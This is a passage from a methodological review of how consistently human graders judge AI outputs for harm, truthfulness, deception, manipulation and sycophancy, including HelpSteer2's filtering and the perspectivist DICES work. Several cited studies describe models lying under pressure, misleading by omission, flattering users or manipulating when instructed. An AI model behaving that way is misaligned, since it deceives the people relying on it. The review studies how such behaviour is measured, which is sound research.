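| Ganguli and colleagues: 0.49 with the attacker and 0.55 without | Yes | The conversations and the cutoff are the same. |
| Van Doren and Ford: 0.804 for text prompts and 0.792 for prompts with images | Yes | The graders and scale are the same and the prompts are matched. |
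| Kim and colleagues: 0.31, and Anyanwu and colleagues: about 0.85 or more for harm | Partly | The scale, statistic and harm rate match, but the rubrics, graders and type of harm differ. |
| Kim and colleagues: 0.63 for prompts and 0.31 for replies | No | The item, scale, statistic and number of graders all differ. |
| Ganguli and colleagues: 0.55, and Ferrao and colleagues: 0.55 | No | One sample is random and the other is borderline by design, and one consists of conversations and the other of prompts. |
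| Van Doren and Ford: 0.82 for GPT-4o, and Ford and colleagues: 0.94 | No | The ratings appear to be the same, so the difference comes from the calculation. |
| Jia and colleagues: 0.82–0.86, and Van Doren and Ford: 0.80 | No | The ICCs may describe a mean of ten graders. |

Several of these studies also report figures for AI judges, most of which are not comparable with the human figures either. Jia and colleagues report a correlation of 0.83 between Claude Haiku 4.5 and their experts on the overall safety score, and an ICC of 0.87 between the experts. The correlation compares the AI judge with the average of ten people, a steadier target than any one of them, and does not show whether the judge is consistently stricter. The kappa of 0.89 elsewhere in the paper measures whether the experts agreed that the test questions and student profiles were realistic, not whether they agreed on safety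 scores.

Knights and colleagues tested whether an AI judge gave systematically higher or lower scores than their two human graders. They found no clear difference on six of seven criteria, but the judge was much harsher on conciseness. This kind of test can detect bias, but it cannot establish agreement on individual conversations, because a judge would pass if it flagged the same number of conversations as the graders but chose different ones.

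Ferrao and colleagues provide a fairer comparison, though on a different question from harm. Two people and an AI judge each decided whether 100 machine-written descriptions of a user's intent were faithful to the prompt. The two people agreed on 80% of them (kappa 0.60), and the AI judge agreed with one of those people, a domain expert, on 74% (kappa 0.48). These figures are comparable because all three used the same rubric on the same items, but with only 100 items, a gap of six percentage points could easily be due to chance.

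## Agreement figures for honesty and truthfulness judgments

Graders of honesty need a rule for answers that are only partly honest. An answer may mix true and false claims, or it may say nothing false but mislead by omitting a fact that would change the reader's mind (paltering). It may also attach "probably" to a doubtful claim, or repeat an error that the model has no reason to doubt. Rubrics treat these cases differently, so agreement figures for "deception" from two studies may measure different things.

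### Truthfulness and honesty

A claim is truthful if it fits the facts. A model is honest if its statements match its beliefs, so a model that states a falsehood it believes is honest but not truthful. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty by comparing a model's statements under pressure to lie with the belief it expresses when asked separately. It gives accuracy its own score.

A grader reading a single transcript can judge truthfulness by checking the claims against reliable sources. Honesty is harder to grade because the transcript usually contains no separate evidence of what the model believes. The model's written reasoning can help, but it may not be accurate.

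Annotation guidelines take opposite approaches to intent. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, told graders not to infer it. A response counted as deceptive if it left the reader with a misleading impression, even if each statement was technically true. *Mitigating Deceptive Alignment via Self-Monitoring* (2025) makes intent central and requires graders to separate intentional misleading from honest error. If a model omits a serious risk by mistake, the response could count as deceptive under the first rule but as an honest error under the second.

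Definitions of honesty can differ even when no human graders are involved. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) reports low agreement between MASK's labels and an AI judge that read the whole transcript. The judge often found lies in responses labelled honest in MASK, and on inspection the researchers frequently agreed with the judge.

### TruthfulQA's thirteen labels

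*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is an early graded scheme for truthfulness. Its 817 questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, invite common misconceptions. Evaluators give each answer one of 13 labels, each with a score that the researchers fixed in advance. Answers that score 0.5 or more count as truthful.

| Score | Labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | true fact; tautology; unknown ("I have no comment") | truthful |
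| 0.9 | mostly true | truthful |
| 0.8 | qualified truth | truthful |
| 0.5 | no truth value; subjective | truthful |
| 0.49 | contradiction | not truthful |
| 0.2 | sometimes true; qualified lie | not truthful |
| 0.1 | mixed true/false; mostly untrue | not truthful |
| 0.0 | false | not truthful |

Lin and colleagues expected evaluators to differ over "true", "mostly true" and "qualified truth", and the cutoff keeps those differences from affecting the result. A disagreement between "mostly true" and "mixed true/false" matters more, because the two scores are 0.8 apart. The scale gives a half-true answer almost no credit.

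The cutoff also separates "no truth value" from "contradiction", which differ by only 0.01. This affects the results for weak models, which often produce nonsense. The smallest UnifiedQA model was truthful on 58.0% of questions, almost the same as the best GPT-3 setup (58.1%), but its average score was 0.408, compared with 0.586 for GPT-3. The small model's "truthful" answers can't have averaged more than 0.70, so many of them probably scored 0.5.

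TruthfulQA gives no kappa or similar agreement figure for its labels. Its three authors graded all the answers themselves, without seeing which model had written them. They also ran two checks with outsiders. One person saw 100 questions, each with a true and a false reference answer, and disagreed with the authors about which was true on 7% of them. Another answered 250 questions, and the authors marked 6% of those answers false. The authors attributed part of both figures to the outsiders' haste and estimated that people who read the instructions would disagree with them on 2–6% of questions.

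Agreement of 93% on a two-way choice corresponds to a kappa of 0.86. However, the first outsider chose between prepared answers and never used the 13 labels, so the check is weak evidence of how consistently people would grade answers written by a model.

### One answer scored in two ways

Evaluations of longer answers often split them into single claims and check each one. *FactCorrector* (2026) states the usual formula:

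factual precision = supported claims / all claims

Suppose a buyer asks whether a kettle is safe, and a model replies: "It passed its safety test in 2019. It switches off when the water boils. It is probably the country's best-selling kettle. It comes with a five-year guarantee." In fact, the guarantee lasts two years, the kettle ranks third in sales, and the maker recalled it last year because the handles came loose.

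Two careful graders each give a single honesty score of 0, 0.5 or 1 to an answer to a buyer's question, and both know that the answer omits a recall. Grader A gives 0.5 because much of the answer is accurate. Grader B gives 0 because the buyer asked about safety and the answer leaves out the recall. They then check the answer's claims one by one.

| Claim | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| passed its safety test in 2019 | supported | supported |
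| switches off when the water boils | supported | supported |
| probably the best-selling kettle | supported | not supported |
| five-year guarantee | not supported | not supported |
| **Score** | 3/4 = 0.75 | 2/4 = 0.50 |

The graders now agree on three of the four claims and disagree only about the third, which is hedged with "probably". Grader A thinks the hedge makes the claim a fair guess, while Grader B thinks the claim is wrong with or without it. The recall no longer affects either score, because no claim in the answer mentions it. Grader B's score has risen from 0 to 0.50, although B's opinion of the answer has not changed.

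The score also depends on how graders divide an answer into claims. If B counts "passed a safety test" and "the test was in 2019" as two claims, B's score becomes 3/5 = 0.60. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of answers about the news, avoids this problem by having a model extract the claims before people check them. Omissions need a separate criterion, which would require graders to decide which missing facts matter.

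### Agreement on single claims

Even when the claims are fixed, agreement between annotators varies widely. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), two annotators checked whether sources supported 100 cited claims. They agreed on 94, for a kappa of 0.81. For *KnowMT-Bench* (2025), three annotators compared single statements with longer answers 1,687 times, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.62. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two annotators answered questions about 300 claims, including whether web pages and Wikipedia supported them. Kappa was between 0.50 and 0.64 on a sample the researchers had balanced across labels.

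The lowest figure for experts comes from NewsBench, whose fact-checking specialists reached an alpha of only 0.39 on claims, although experts reached 0.83 when sorting sources by type. Wilde and colleagues had told the fact-checkers to answer "false" only when evidence clearly contradicted the claim and "true" otherwise. Even with this rule for unclear cases, graders can still disagree about whether a contradiction is clear.

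They also had to look for evidence themselves, and two people may find different pages. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), two additional annotators relabelled 50 claims using the passage behind the original judgment. All three sets of labels matched on 94% of the claims. Giving everyone the same passage removes one source of disagreement, though the studies also differ in other ways.

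Annotators also disagree about whether a claim is fully or only partially supported. *SimInter* (2026), a study of simulated users for recommender systems, had three annotators label claims as supported, partially supported, unsupported or contradicted. In 32% of comparisons between two annotators, one chose "supported" and the other "partially supported". One annotator used "supported" for only 25% of claims, far less often than the other two. When the researchers merged the two labels, annotators agreed on 89–93% of claims, but kappa was only 0.11 to 0.37 because so few claims fell outside the merged label. An AI judge may also draw the line between full and partial support differently from people. In the *Single-Round Vector RAG* study, the two human annotators labelled 78 and 82 of the 100 claims as supported, while the AI scorer's first run labelled 32 as supported.

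Graders seem to have some idea of when they will disagree. *VeriTrail* (2025) let annotators report uncertainty about a claim. Alpha was 0.68 on the 56% of claims where no annotator reported uncertainty, and lower on the rest.

### Deception and sycophancy

Some of the highest figures come from studies of outright deception. In *DECOR* (2026), two specialists labelled 600 scenarios for falsification, concealment and equivocation. Kappa was 0.84 for the models' responses, though only 0.55 for scenarios about education. *Lies We Can See* (2026) had people label the deceptive acts of "imposter" agents in a game, and kappa was 0.79. In *Four Bridges* (2026), which also used a game, three annotators reached an alpha of 0.71, but they labelled only 24 runs. Games probably make the task easier, since the rules fix what is true and which player has a reason to mislead.

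Members of the public were much less consistent when grading subtler forms of misleading language. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) recruited 1,200 people and had ten of them judge each of 30 scenarios on each of four criteria. Alpha was 0.18 for empty rhetoric, 0.18 for unverified claims, 0.11 for paltering and 0.03 for weasel words. *Machine Bullshit* attributes these values to the subjectivity of the judgments. But participants saw only the user's question and the model's reply, and a person can't reliably recognise a misleading omission without knowing what was left out, so the paltering figure may partly reflect missing information.

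In a second experiment, participants saw the AI judge's verdict and reasoning first, and between 89% and 96% agreed with it. *Machine Bullshit* acknowledges that seeing the verdict probably influenced them, so this result does not show that people would have reached the same judgments independently.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. People can often agree on whether it occurred but disagree about its type or degree. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), three of the researchers labelled 200 items. Fleiss' kappa was 0.87 on whether the model's answer was sycophantic, but pairwise kappa was only 0.35 to 0.46 on how the model's reasoning had drifted.

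*The Granularity Gap* (2026) found a similar drop with a 1-to-5 scale. Its five raters had an average pairwise kappa of 0.58 on the yes/no verdict and 0.21 on the score. If the second figure is an unweighted kappa, it counts near misses as full disagreements, which may explain part of the difference. The panel was also small and not independent. The author, three relatives and one other person rated 73 responses. An earlier version reported a kappa of 0.71, but the author withdrew that figure because it did not reproduce. It seems to have come from 18 responses and to have left out an annotator who agreed with none of the others.

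Graders agree more on some criteria for sycophancy than on others. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) had three annotators assess 48 interactions. Alpha was 0.46 on whether the user had given a cue to agree with, 0.64 on whether the model had shifted towards the user and 0.72 on whether the response was worse as a result. Alpha for the final classification was 0.67.

Warmth can also confuse judgments of sycophancy. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) scores empathy separately so that a reply does not count as sycophantic merely for being kind. The first level of failure on its four-point scale is a fault that would disappear if one clause were repaired or removed. This gives the AI judge that does the scoring a more concrete test than "slightly sycophantic" would.

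### Ranking answers by manipulativeness

Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025), in *But what is your honest answer?*, asked people to compare a small model's answers to 130 questions. The model answered each question in three ways: normally, under an instruction to manipulate the user (for example, by implying expertise it did not have), and under the same instruction after the researchers altered its internal activity to make it more honest. Three annotators per question chose the most and least manipulative answers and rated each answer's correctness from 0 to 5.

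Krippendorff's alpha was between −0.03 and 0.04 for the single choices, 0.20 for the full ranking and 0.12 for correctness. Leaving out four categories in which the normal and manipulative answers were hard to tell apart raised alpha only to 0.23 for the full ranking and 0.17 for correctness.

Eshuijs and colleagues attribute the low alpha to the ambiguity of subtle manipulation and to skewed ratings, which can lower alpha even when graders often agree. In 72% of ratings, annotators judged the manipulative answer more manipulative than the normal one. Two people choosing independently at that rate would agree in 0.72² + 0.28² ≈ 60% of cases. The annotators agreed in 59%, so although skew explains why chance agreement was high, it doesn't explain why they failed to exceed it.

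The annotators may still have noticed the manipulation, even with an alpha near zero. Suppose that every manipulative answer was worse, and each annotator independently missed this 28% of the time. Alpha would be close to zero because the questions would not differ in any way that annotators could agree on. The average result would still be sound, but a single annotator's verdict on a particular answer would be unreliable. In the nine categories that the researchers kept, the manipulative answer had the worse combined rating on 92% of questions.

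### How many studies report agreement between people

The table lists 16 studies from 2025 and 2026 that report agreement between people on claims, deception, manipulation or sycophancy. It includes *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), which reports only percent agreement between its annotators.

| Study | What people judged | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|
| *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* | claims, supported or not | kappa 0.81 |
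| *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* | claims, same evidence | 94% |
| *VeriTrail* | claims without reported uncertainty | alpha 0.68 |
| *KnowMT-Bench* | claims against a longer answer | Fleiss' kappa 0.62 |
| *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* | claims, three questions | kappa 0.50–0.64 |
| Wilde and colleagues | claims, true or false | alpha 0.39 |
| *SimInter* | claims, four levels binarised | kappa 0.11–0.37 |
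| *DECOR* | deception in responses | kappa 0.84 |
| *Lies We Can See* | deceptive acts in a game | kappa 0.79 |
| *Four Bridges* | type of deception in a game | alpha 0.71 |
| *Machine Bullshit* | four forms of misleading language, yes/no | alpha 0.03–0.18 |
| Eshuijs and colleagues | ranking by manipulativeness | alpha 0.20 |
| *Talked Out of the Truth* | sycophancy, yes/no | Fleiss' kappa 0.87 |
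| *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* | sycophancy, three classes | alpha 0.67 |
| *The Granularity Gap* | sycophancy, yes/no and 1–5 | kappa 0.58 and 0.21 |
| *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* | sycophantic agreement | 75% |

Studies fairly often report how much people agree when judging honesty and truthfulness, but few report agreement on degrees of honesty. Only *SimInter*, *The Granularity Gap* and the manipulativeness study collected graded scores or rankings, and all three found low agreement.

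Some of the best-known figures in this area measure agreement between humans and automated graders rather than between human graders. MASK's 86.4% is the agreement between the researchers' manual labels and the automated pipeline. *PersistBench* (2026) reports a weighted kappa of 0.73 between an AI judge and human labels for graded sycophancy. The judge matched the human score exactly on only 27 of 50 samples.

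## The view that disagreement is grader error to be reduced

The simplest explanation for disagreement is that graders make mistakes, such as skimming long answers, forgetting parts of the rubric or clicking the wrong number. On this view, a score should measure the answer, which is the same whoever reads it. If one grader gives an answer 1 for harm and another gives it 3, the difference comes from the graders, and a developer who wants to know about the answer should try to remove that difference.

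This view assumes that the rubric defines what graders score, even if their own ideas of harm differ. Two people can disagree about whether an insult is hateful and still agree on whether it meets a written definition of hate speech. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls this approach "prescriptive" and contrasts it with "descriptive" labelling, which asks graders for their own beliefs. A social media company training a moderation model needs labels that follow its content policy, so a grader who applies a personal standard instead has not done the task. Under the prescriptive approach, disagreement means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were inadequate. Better instructions, training, screening and adjudication can fix either problem.

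### Clearer instructions

Röttger's team tested the effect of instructions in a randomised experiment. They divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give a personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

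Annotators were assigned to groups at random, so the detailed guidelines probably caused the higher agreement. Skewed labels do not explain it, because the published figures imply that annotators used the rarer label for about 17% of posts under the detailed guidelines and about 20% in the other two groups, which makes chance agreement similar in all three. The short definition made no measurable difference. Annotators who received it tended to disagree on the same posts as those who gave personal opinions, and Röttger and colleagues conclude that the annotators given the definition probably relied on their own views.

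This is strong evidence that instructions can remove disagreement, at least for yes/no labels on short posts. It also suggests that many low agreement figures reflect poor guidelines. *Thomson* (2026) cites a review of guidelines for human evaluation in language research, which found at least one flaw in 77% of them. The flaws included ambiguous definitions, unclear rating scales and missing rules for edge cases. Some other flaws, such as ethical oversights, need not affect agreement.

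### Training and screening

Many safety projects now train graders before the main task. For *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark of AI tutors, annotators studied a guide to 11 risk categories that gave a clearly safe, a clearly unsafe and a borderline example of each. They then labelled a pilot set independently, discussed their disagreements and had to match at least 80% of the researchers' reference labels before continuing.

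The best test of training is whether graders agree more on answers they have not yet discussed. In *Shedding New Light on the Language of the Dark Web* (2022), ten annotators labelled three successive batches of 50 documents, with a discussion and revised guidelines after each batch. Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.67 to 0.72 and then 0.88. Agreement rose less steadily in *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses* (2025), where two annotators labelled psychological defence mechanisms in supportive conversations. Over four rounds with new conversations, kappa was 0.496, 0.426, 0.642 and 0.667. In the main task it was 0.639, though software also suggested labels, which may have helped the annotators agree. Neither study had an untrained comparison group, so some of the change could come from easier batches.

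Agreement on items that graders have already discussed is much weaker evidence of consistency. In *Benchmark on Peer Review Toxic Detection* (2025), three annotators labelled 50 sentences from reviews of scientific papers and then discussed their differences. The two who agreed most, with a kappa of 0.83 after the discussion, then labelled 300 new sentences. Their kappa on these was 0.60 at first and 0.92 after another discussion. They could settle most of their differences, but 0.60 is a better guide to how consistently they would label the next sentence.

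Safety studies often report agreement of this second kind. For *ReasoningShield* (2025), three experts labelled 50 samples of models' reasoning as harmful, potentially harmful or safe, with an initial Fleiss' kappa of 0.71. They then discussed their disagreements until kappa reached 0.80, so the final figure depends on when they stopped. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025), which scores harm as 0, 0.5 or 1, reports a kappa of 0.74 on samples where the initial votes had split three ways. This figure cannot describe the initial votes, because three different scores on every sample would give a kappa of −0.5. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a content moderation benchmark, avoids the problem by excluding its training examples from the reported agreement.

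The most detailed study of training graders to give partial credit comes from education. In *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks*, Beckman, Burke and colleagues (2024) had four undergraduates and an instructor score students' answers as 0, 1 or 2. When the graders had only a model solution and spoken instructions, their agreement (AC2) was 0.688. After a week of training, and with a detailed rubric, it was 0.784 on new answers. Ten weeks later they scored those answers again and reached 0.778, so the improvement lasted. Because the rubric and the training were introduced together, the study cannot separate their effects.

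Even then, the undergraduates matched their own scores from ten weeks earlier with a quadratic-weighted kappa of only 0.57 to 0.74, about as well as they matched the instructor. This supports the error view, because a grader who gives the same answer a different score on another day is probably not expressing a settled difference of opinion.

Screening removes graders whom training has not helped. Testing companies often mix answers that experts have already scored into a grader's normal work. NCIEA's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes how they use the results to decide whether to retrain the grader, rescore the grader's work or dismiss the grader. Unlike comparing graders with each other, this method can catch a mistake that most graders share. But it depends on the experts being right, and it fails careful graders who reject the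 experts' interpretation along with careless ones.

Short tests also misclassify graders. On a 30-item pilot like the one in *SafeTutors*, a grader who would match 75% of reference labels in the long run has about a one in three chance of reaching 80%.

### HelpSteer2

HelpSteer2, a dataset that the chipmaker NVIDIA released for training reward models, is the best-documented attempt to reduce disagreement in graded scores. About 1,000 US-based graders, recruited through the contractor Scale AI, scored models' answers to prompts that came mostly from real ChatGPT users (Wang, Dong and colleagues, *HelpSteer2*, 2024). They rated each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each level had a written description. A 2 for correctness, for example, meant a mixture of correct and incorrect information.

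Three people graded each answer. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points, two more people graded it. Each answer had 3.41 graders on average, so about one in five needed the extra pair. Graders also scored the two answers to each prompt one after the other, so that a much better answer would get a clearly higher score.

The table gives the quadratic-weighted kappa between graders at three stages, along with each attribute's correlation with helpfulness in the finished dataset.

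| Attribute | Initial collection | After improvements | After final filter | Gain from final filter | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 0.085 | 1.00 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 0.078 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.041 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.011 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.012 | 0.06 |

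The rise in agreement on helpfulness from 0.465 to 0.706 reflects both better instructions and the removal of ratings. NVIDIA and Scale AI clarified edge cases, such as whether coherence covers earlier parts of a conversation and how to score helpfulness when the prompt is unclear. At least two people also reviewed each rating. The contractor removed ratings from graders it did not trust or who often disagreed with others. Some answers had up to five sets of scores, and the project kept only the three that agreed most.

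The rise from 0.706 to 0.791 came entirely from removing data. The researchers dropped about 10% of the samples, which were prompts where the remaining helpfulness scores for either answer differed by more than 2 points. Across all stages, they excluded roughly half of all annotations.

The table shows that the final filter, which selected on helpfulness, raised agreement most for helpfulness and the closely related attribute of correctness. It barely changed agreement on complexity and verbosity, which have little to do with helpfulness.

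Those two attributes also help in judging the earlier stage, when agreement on them rose by 0.12 and 0.19. If the project chose the three closest graders by their helpfulness scores, this would have had little effect on agreement about verbosity. Clearer instructions or the removal of careless graders probably made a real difference. Wang and colleagues give no figure between the two stages, so nobody can tell how much each step contributed.

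### How selection raises agreement

Suppose the first three graders give an answer 0, 1 and 4 for helpfulness. The gap exceeds 2 points, so two more people grade it and give 0 and 4. The mean of all five scores is 1.8, while the mean of the three closest scores (0, 0 and 1) is 0.33.

Quadratic weights penalise the average squared gap between pairs of scores, which falls from 8.4 to 0.67. Agreement improves greatly, though no grader has changed their mind or learned anything about the rubric. The answer also passes the final filter, because the remaining scores differ by only 1 point. A reader of the finished dataset would see an answer that graders agreed was unhelpful, even though two of the five had given it full marks.

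The result can also depend heavily on one grader. If the grader who gave 1 had given 3, the three closest scores would have been 3, 4 and 4, and the final score would have been 3.67 instead of 0.33. The mean of all five would have moved only from 1.8 to 2.2.

Selection can even create agreement where there is none. If five graders label each answer yes or no by tossing coins, at least three labels always match. Keeping the three closest labels therefore produces perfect agreement on every item. Kappa would be 1, even though the labels would contain no information about the answers.

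NVIDIA's next dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), shows the size of this effect in real data. Graders compared two answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. The quadratic-weighted kappa of the raw scores was 0.489. It rose to 0.843 when the researchers kept the three closest scores for each task and dropped the 10% of tasks where these still differed by more than 2 points. It rose again, to 0.878, when they dropped the 22% of samples with an average near zero. This filtering involved no new grading, but its first stage raised kappa by 0.354, more than the whole increase for helpfulness in HelpSteer2.

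Filtering can still improve a dataset, since many outlying scores are mistakes, and reward models trained on HelpSteer2 performed well. But someone who hired new graders under the same guidelines should expect agreement closer to 0.489 than to 0.878. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used the same selection rule on a larger dataset. They report a kappa of 0.890, also calculated only on the scores left after filtering, and attribute it to recruitment, quality control and filtering together.

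### Adjudication rules

Most projects need one final score for each answer, so they need a rule for conflicting scores. The table shows the results of applying several rules to two sets of harm scores from 0 to 4. In the first set, a grader clicked 4 by mistake. In the second, all the graders read the reply carefully but disagreed about whether general information about a poison counts as help with a crime.

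| Rule | A slip: 0, 0, 0, 1, 4 | A real difference: 0, 0, 1, 4, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all five | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Median | 0 | 1 |
| Majority (at least three the same) | 0 | no result |
| Mean of the closest three | 0 | 0.33 |
| Decision by another expert | probably 0 | depends on the expert's view |
| Discussion to consensus | probably 0 | depends on who persuades whom |

Every rule except the plain mean handles the slip well. For the real difference, the final score depends on the choice of rule, and none of the numerical results shows that the graders were divided. The median of 1 looks like mild harm, an opinion that only one grader held. A majority vote at least reveals the problem here, because no score has a majority. But if the researchers binarised the scores at 2, it would return "not harmful" by three votes to two, and the final label would look the same as one from a unanimous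 panel.

An expert adjudicator can check facts and enforce a policy, so this rule suits projects that want to apply one definition. *RuleSafe-VL* uses a separate adjudicator when its two annotators interpret a moderation rule differently. When the dispute is about values, however, the final label is only the adjudicator's opinion. In Kim and colleagues' disability study, one person settled every disputed reply.

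Discussion has an advantage when the outlier is right. Suppose the 4 in the first set came from the only grader who recognised that a reply's chemical instructions would work. The median, the majority and the closest three would all discard the best judgment. In a discussion, that grader could explain the danger and the others could correct their scores. But discussion also lets a confident grader win over graders who had good reasons to disagree. Ahmadi, in *A Study of Raters' Behavior in Scoring L2 Speaking Performance*, reports mixed results from earlier research on resolving scores through discussion, and suggests using discussion for training instead. The five raters in Ahmadi's study graded more easily and confidently after discussing their scores.

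Researchers can also have annotators review their disagreements without forcing a consensus. For *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024), annotators reviewed the majority label for each recording and flagged any they disputed. They then discussed the flagged recordings and used the label "No consensus" if they still disagreed. The separate label "Cannot say" meant they agreed that the toxicity was impossible to determine. In *ToxiREX* (2026), annotators rechecked their work after seeing each other's choices and recorded whether each disagreement was a mistake. Both procedures give some evidence about which disagreements are errors, which a median or a vote cannot provide.

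Johnson (2000), in *The relation between score resolution methods and interrater reliability*, compared four methods that testing agencies commonly used to resolve disagreements between graders. Some appeared to inflate reliability, and the choice of method could change the percentage of papers that passed. The failure rate of a safety evaluation with a cutoff may likewise depend on how the researchers resolve disagreements.

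### Disagreement that remains

Even with instructions and training, graders do not always come close to perfect agreement. Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, had 15 people, five of the paper's authors and ten paid experts, grade models' answers to questions about Korean culture and society from 1 to 5. The graders had a scoring rubric, a reference answer that deserved a 5 and a 30-minute training session, and they had to justify each score. Two people graded each answer independently. Their scores matched for only 52.2% of answers, differed by one point for 30.7% and differed by two or more points for 17.1%.

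Some of this was carelessness. Son and colleagues found that large gaps often involved graders who gave several answers the same score after very little time, or who took more than 1,000 seconds over one answer. The study does not show that training failed, since it reports no agreement figure from before the training and one session is fairly short. But it shows that a project can follow most of the standard advice and still have graders disagree on nearly half of the answers. The researchers averaged scores that were one point apart and excluded answers with larger gaps from the finished dataset.

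A later study of HelpSteer2 suggests that much of what the filters removed was not due to carelessness. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) restored the excluded ratings and examined a sample of cases where graders favoured different answers. Errors in an answer, which a grader might overlook or consider minor, played a part in 24% of these cases. Disagreement over the right length for an answer played a part in 44%.

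*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement as noise if correcting a mistake or clarifying the task would settle it, but says researchers should record disagreement that comes from graders' beliefs and experiences. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), which defines error as a failure to follow instructions, describes earlier research on managers who treated all low agreement as error. These managers rejected the work of large numbers of annotators and refused to pay for it, even though widespread disagreement more likely meant that the task was ambiguous or impossible. Graders who expect this treatment have a reason to guess what most others will answer, which would raise agreement without making the scores more accurate.

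## The view that disagreement shows differences between people

On this view, if one grader gives an answer 1 for harm and another gives it 3, both may be right, because harm depends partly on who reads the answer, who has to live with its effects and what those people value. A joke about a religion can amuse one reader and humiliate another, even though both understand it correctly. Researchers who train or screen graders until they agree, or who use the majority score, are therefore choosing some people's judgment over others', perhaps without realizing it.

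Aggregation makes these differences hard to see because majority vote overrides the labels of minority groups, as Gordon and colleagues (2022) point out in *Jury Learning*. Suppose 80 of 100 graders belong to group A, where 20% consider a reply unsafe, and 20 belong to group B, where 90% do. In total, 34% call the reply unsafe, so the majority label is "safe". If 50 graders were recruited from each group instead, and the rates within each group stayed the same, the total would be 55% and the label would be "unsafe".

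### The argument against one correct answer

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, made this argument about data annotation in general. They call it a myth that every item has one correct interpretation, citing a task in which crowdworkers named the relation between two terms in medical sentences. The workers all agreed about a sentence saying that antibiotics are the first-line treatment for typhus, but disagreed about one saying that, with antibiotics in short supply, people used DDT against the insects that spread typhus. The second sentence implies that antibiotics treat typhus but doesn't state it. The disagreement showed that this sentence was unclear, which a single label would have hidden.

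Aroyo and Welty also object to detailed guidelines. In their experience, these remove disagreement without improving quality, because they require annotators to make choices they may not believe in. This objection may also apply to the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, where detailed guidelines raised average agreement to 93.7%. The guideline writers had settled the disputed cases in advance, so the agreement doesn't show that their definition matches what readers find hateful.

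Instead of using a graded scale, they give many people a simple choice and count the answers. They write that people are "particularly bad at uniformly choosing from scales", but that the share who pick an option can measure degree. If 6 of 15 graders call a reply harmful, it scores 0.4. In their medical task, 15 workers per sentence was the smallest number that gave a stable distribution. For harm, though, a score of 0.4 could describe a mildly rude reply that leaves everyone slightly unsure, or one that deeply offends two-fifths of its readers.

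The typhus sentence is ambiguous for all readers, whatever their values, so it supports only half of the view. The other half, that graders' backgrounds and values lead them to different judgments, needs evidence about the graders. Aroyo and Welty also don't treat all disagreement as informative. They label a worker low quality if the worker consistently disagrees with the crowd and doesn't generally agree with any other worker.

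### DICES

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected evidence about the graders. They reject the assumption that safety has a single ground truth, and use demographic categories as stand-ins for social experiences that are hard to measure directly. They avoid calling differences between groups "bias" because the word implies that the differences should be removed.

The smaller of their two datasets, DICES-350, contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. A pool of 123 graders in the United States, recruited for balance across age and ethnic groups, rated every conversation. The researchers dropped 19 graders for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving the same label throughout. The remaining 104 gave 36,400 overall ratings. The larger dataset, DICES-990, contains 990 conversations rated by graders in India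 and the United States. Each conversation has 60 to 70 ratings, while most annotation projects collect three to five per item.

Just over 60% of the DICES-350 ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". In-house safety experts also labelled each conversation and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. In nearly all of these cases, the experts called the conversation unsafe and the crowd called it safe. Even a vote among 104 people therefore differs a good deal from the judgment of the specialists who write grading guidelines.

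The overall rating, however, magnifies small errors, because graders answered 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and endorsements, and one "yes" made the whole conversation unsafe. A grader who wrongly answered "yes" to 1% of the questions would call about 15% of faultless conversations unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet separate sincere differences of belief from error and poor task design.

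### Agreement inside and outside a group

If a shared background shapes judgment, members of a group should agree more with each other than with outsiders. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, turned this into a test and applied it to DICES-350. Their main measure is

group association index = agreement within the group / agreement between members and non-members

The index divides Krippendorff's alpha for the group by a similar coefficient that pairs each member with outsiders. An index of 1 means membership makes no difference, and a higher value means members share a perspective to some extent. To test whether a value could be due to chance, the researchers shuffled the demographic profiles among the graders, left the ratings unchanged and recalculated the index many times.

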